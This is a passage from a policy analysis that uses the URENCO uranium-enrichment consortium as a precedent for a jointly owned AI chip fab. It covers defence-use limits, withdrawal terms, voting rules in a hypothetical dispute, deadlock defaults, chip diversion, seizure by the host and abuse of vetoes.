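Uranium enrichment is a weak precedent for controlling how members use a jointly owned fab's chips. The Treaty of Almelo bans URENCO from making weapons-grade uranium for weapons, but Britain's 2026 request showed that it leaves considerable room for other military work. Inspectors can also distinguish reactor fuel from weapons material by measuring it, but the same accelerator can be used to plan bombing raids or forecast the weather. A rule for chips therefore has to cover where members install them and what they run on them.

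Militaries would not welcome foreign inspectors in their data centres. The MIRI draft would allow more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites, but much of the technology is immature. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, examined twenty ways to monitor or restrict AI hardware and found that the mechanisms a treaty would need most were the least developed. Meters built into the chips, for example, might take eighteen months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough. Until then, the 5% limit would depend heavily on members' honesty.

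#### Withdrawal

A member could leave after ten years by giving one year's notice. It would lose its right to new chips on the day it gave notice, and the other members would repay its investment in instalments as long as it kept accepting inspections of the chips it already had.

The ten-year period, the notice period and the continuing duties come from the Treaty of Almelo. Stopping deliveries during the notice period has no precedent, but without that rule a member with 23% of the output could take almost 2.5 million more accelerators before it left. Eurodif's dispute with Iran is a reason to write down the repayment terms at the start.

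If the host wanted to leave, production would stop until the partners had agreed on a price for the plant or moved the equipment they owned. The host might ignore this rule, but the other partners would then have clear grounds to tell suppliers to stop delivering parts.

### A dispute over defence chips

Suppose four partners own the fab. The host has 40%, and partners A, B and C have 23%, 22% and 15%. A is entitled to 2,484,000 accelerators a year, of which it may use about 124,000 for defence. It asks for another 500,000 for its armed forces. The others object, either because they fear an arms race or because the chips would have to come from their allocations or from a higher ceiling.

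| How the partners decide | If all the others object | If the host changes its mind and supports A |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | A gets nothing extra | A gets nothing extra, because B or C can refuse |
| Simple majority, by share | A loses, 23% to 77% | A wins, 63% to 37% |
| Two-thirds majority, by share | A loses | A loses, because 63% is not enough |
| The host decides | A gets nothing extra | A gets the chips |

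Unanimity protects the smallest partner best. It would have given C the same power the Dutch used over the Brazilian contract, although C paid for only 15% of the plant. Under a simple majority, A and the host could together outvote B and C. Host control makes the other partners' shares irrelevant, and if A were the host, it could take the chips despite the others' objections.

Even an effective refusal might not keep chips from A's armed forces. A could buy 500,000 accelerators elsewhere for its civilian companies and move the fab's chips to military data centres. The partners would notice only if inspectors could check how A used the fab's chips.

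Control under weighted voting also depends on which shares count. Forethought's plan would give the United States 52% of the equity, enough to control ordinary decisions. Major decisions would need a two-thirds majority. The main version of the plan also requires the consent of two-thirds of the founders, or six of nine, but the attached draft treaty leaves this requirement out. Companies could buy up to 23% of the equity but could not vote. If they bought the full 23% and the partners counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, which is a two-thirds majority. To prevent the United States from making major decisions alone, a fab with the same structure would need to calculate majorities on all shares or require the founders' consent as well.

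#### What happens when nobody gives way

A's request fails under unanimity, but the fab continues to produce at the old ceiling. The dispute becomes more serious when the three years end and the partners have to agree on a new one. A can now refuse any ceiling that does not include its 500,000 chips, so the outcome depends on what the rules say about an expired ceiling:

- If the limit disappears, A benefits from refusing, and so does any partner that wants more chips.
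- If production stops, A can threaten everybody's supply. A partner that wanted a halt for safety reasons could also get one by itself.
- If the old limit stays, the chips keep coming, but partners that are content with the limit have no reason to negotiate.

Under the MIRI draft, the effect of a deadlock between the United States and China depends on whether inspectors can monitor the fab. The two countries can limit chip production only if both agree, so a deadlock leaves monitored fabs without a limit. A fab that inspectors cannot monitor must stop making AI chips until the agreement's technical body accepts the monitoring there. Either country can veto that body's decisions, so a deadlock would prolong the halt.

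URENCO's rules were similarly mixed. If the Joint Committee could not agree on an export, the uranium stayed where it was, and if it could not agree on a new site, nobody built there. But a disagreement in the committee did not automatically stop a plant that was already running.

For a fab intended to slow AI development, the old ceiling could continue for one year and then fall by 10% a year until the partners agreed on a new one. In the example, it would fall from 21.6 million H100-equivalents to 19.4 million and then 17.5 million. A would lose chips by holding out, and a partner that wanted a complete halt could not get one immediately. This default would still favour partners that want less production, so it suits only a fab whose purpose is restraint. Owners who mainly want a secure supply should keep the old ceiling in force.

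Dangerous developments might require a faster response. The MIRI draft lets the head of the technical body change some limits on AI training immediately, but the change expires after thirty days unless the council approves it. A joint fab could give its director the same power to cut output. If approval had to be unanimous, any one partner could end the cut after thirty days by withholding it, so the power would do little more than give the partners time to negotiate.

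### Whether joint ownership would prevent secret diversion

The best argument for multinational staff is that people with different loyalties would have to cooperate to cheat. The IAEA group thought deeper involvement by a multinational team would reduce the risk of diversion, provided its members did not collude. It also expected partners to watch one another, and inspectors to monitor a few large sites more effectively than many small ones.

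If the operator of a large fab recorded 1% of its working chips as defective, it could divert 108,000 accelerators a year. According to the MIRI draft's commentary, data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and intelligence services could probably find some with only 10,000. But a government could divide the stolen chips among many smaller sites, so it would be easier to stop the theft at the plant than to find the chips afterwards.

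Partners could track the fab's chips without access to the secret process by stationing their own staff only where workers test, package, ship and destroy chips. The MIRI draft treats a broken chip as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction, which would make false scrap records much less useful. If another company packages the chips, the partners would need observers there too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends records for every transfer along the supply chain, as well as cameras, inspectors and interviews with employees at the fab.

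None of this requires ownership, since an inspection agreement could place the same people in a private fab. But partners who own the plant would have a stronger reason to look closely, because anyone diverting chips would also be stealing from them. Owners could also compare scrap rates with the accounts, which outside inspectors might never see, and ask why costs had risen.

#### The host could still seize the plant

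Foreign staff can report a seizure but cannot prevent it. Scheinman thought having partners would make a host government hesitate, because breaking a promise to several countries does more political damage than changing policy at a national plant. A government that believed advanced AI would decide a war might accept that damage.

A seized fab would probably decline without foreign parts and engineers, but the host would still have whatever was in the building. At 10.8 million accelerators a year, one month's output is 900,000. The partners could ship chips every few days and package them in another country, so that the host would capture mostly unfinished wafers. Forethought wants data centres to have "kill switches" that the leaders of all the founding countries can reach, partly to protect against seizure by the United States. A similar switch at a fab would need careful rules, because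 a partner that could use it alone could stop production whenever it lost a vote.

#### A veto is useful to competitors

A member with its own chip industry could reject the fab's customers on invented security grounds and then sell to them itself. It might also prefer a low ceiling on output to raise prices. If cutting output by 10% raised the price by more than 11%, the fab would earn more. The partners would then have to ask whether a member that called for lower output was worried about AI or about its profits.

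The owners of a fab could let managers choose among approved customers, as ETC's managers decide on most of the parents' centrifuge orders. The owners would use the veto only when approving or rejecting a customer. An independent panel could review refusals in secret. Almelo's arbitration would be a poor model for this review, because a member that abused its veto could also block the arbitration on security grounds.

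#### URENCO's members were already allies

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were military allies, and all three worried about the American monopoly. Scheinman noted that nearly all the multinational nuclear ventures had joined technologically advanced West European countries with common interests. He doubted that the ventures' experience would transfer easily to a more varied group, and thought that institutions could reinforce a consensus but not create one. Eurodif's dispute with Iran supports his view.

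This objection is hardest to answer for a fab with a ceiling on its output. Close allies could probably run one, but limiting only their chips would leave their rivals free to expand. A worldwide limit would need both the United States and China, which trust each other far less than URENCO's founders did. Under the MIRI draft, each country would also gather its own evidence of the other's compliance and could demand inspections, so neither would have to rely solely on a shared organisation.
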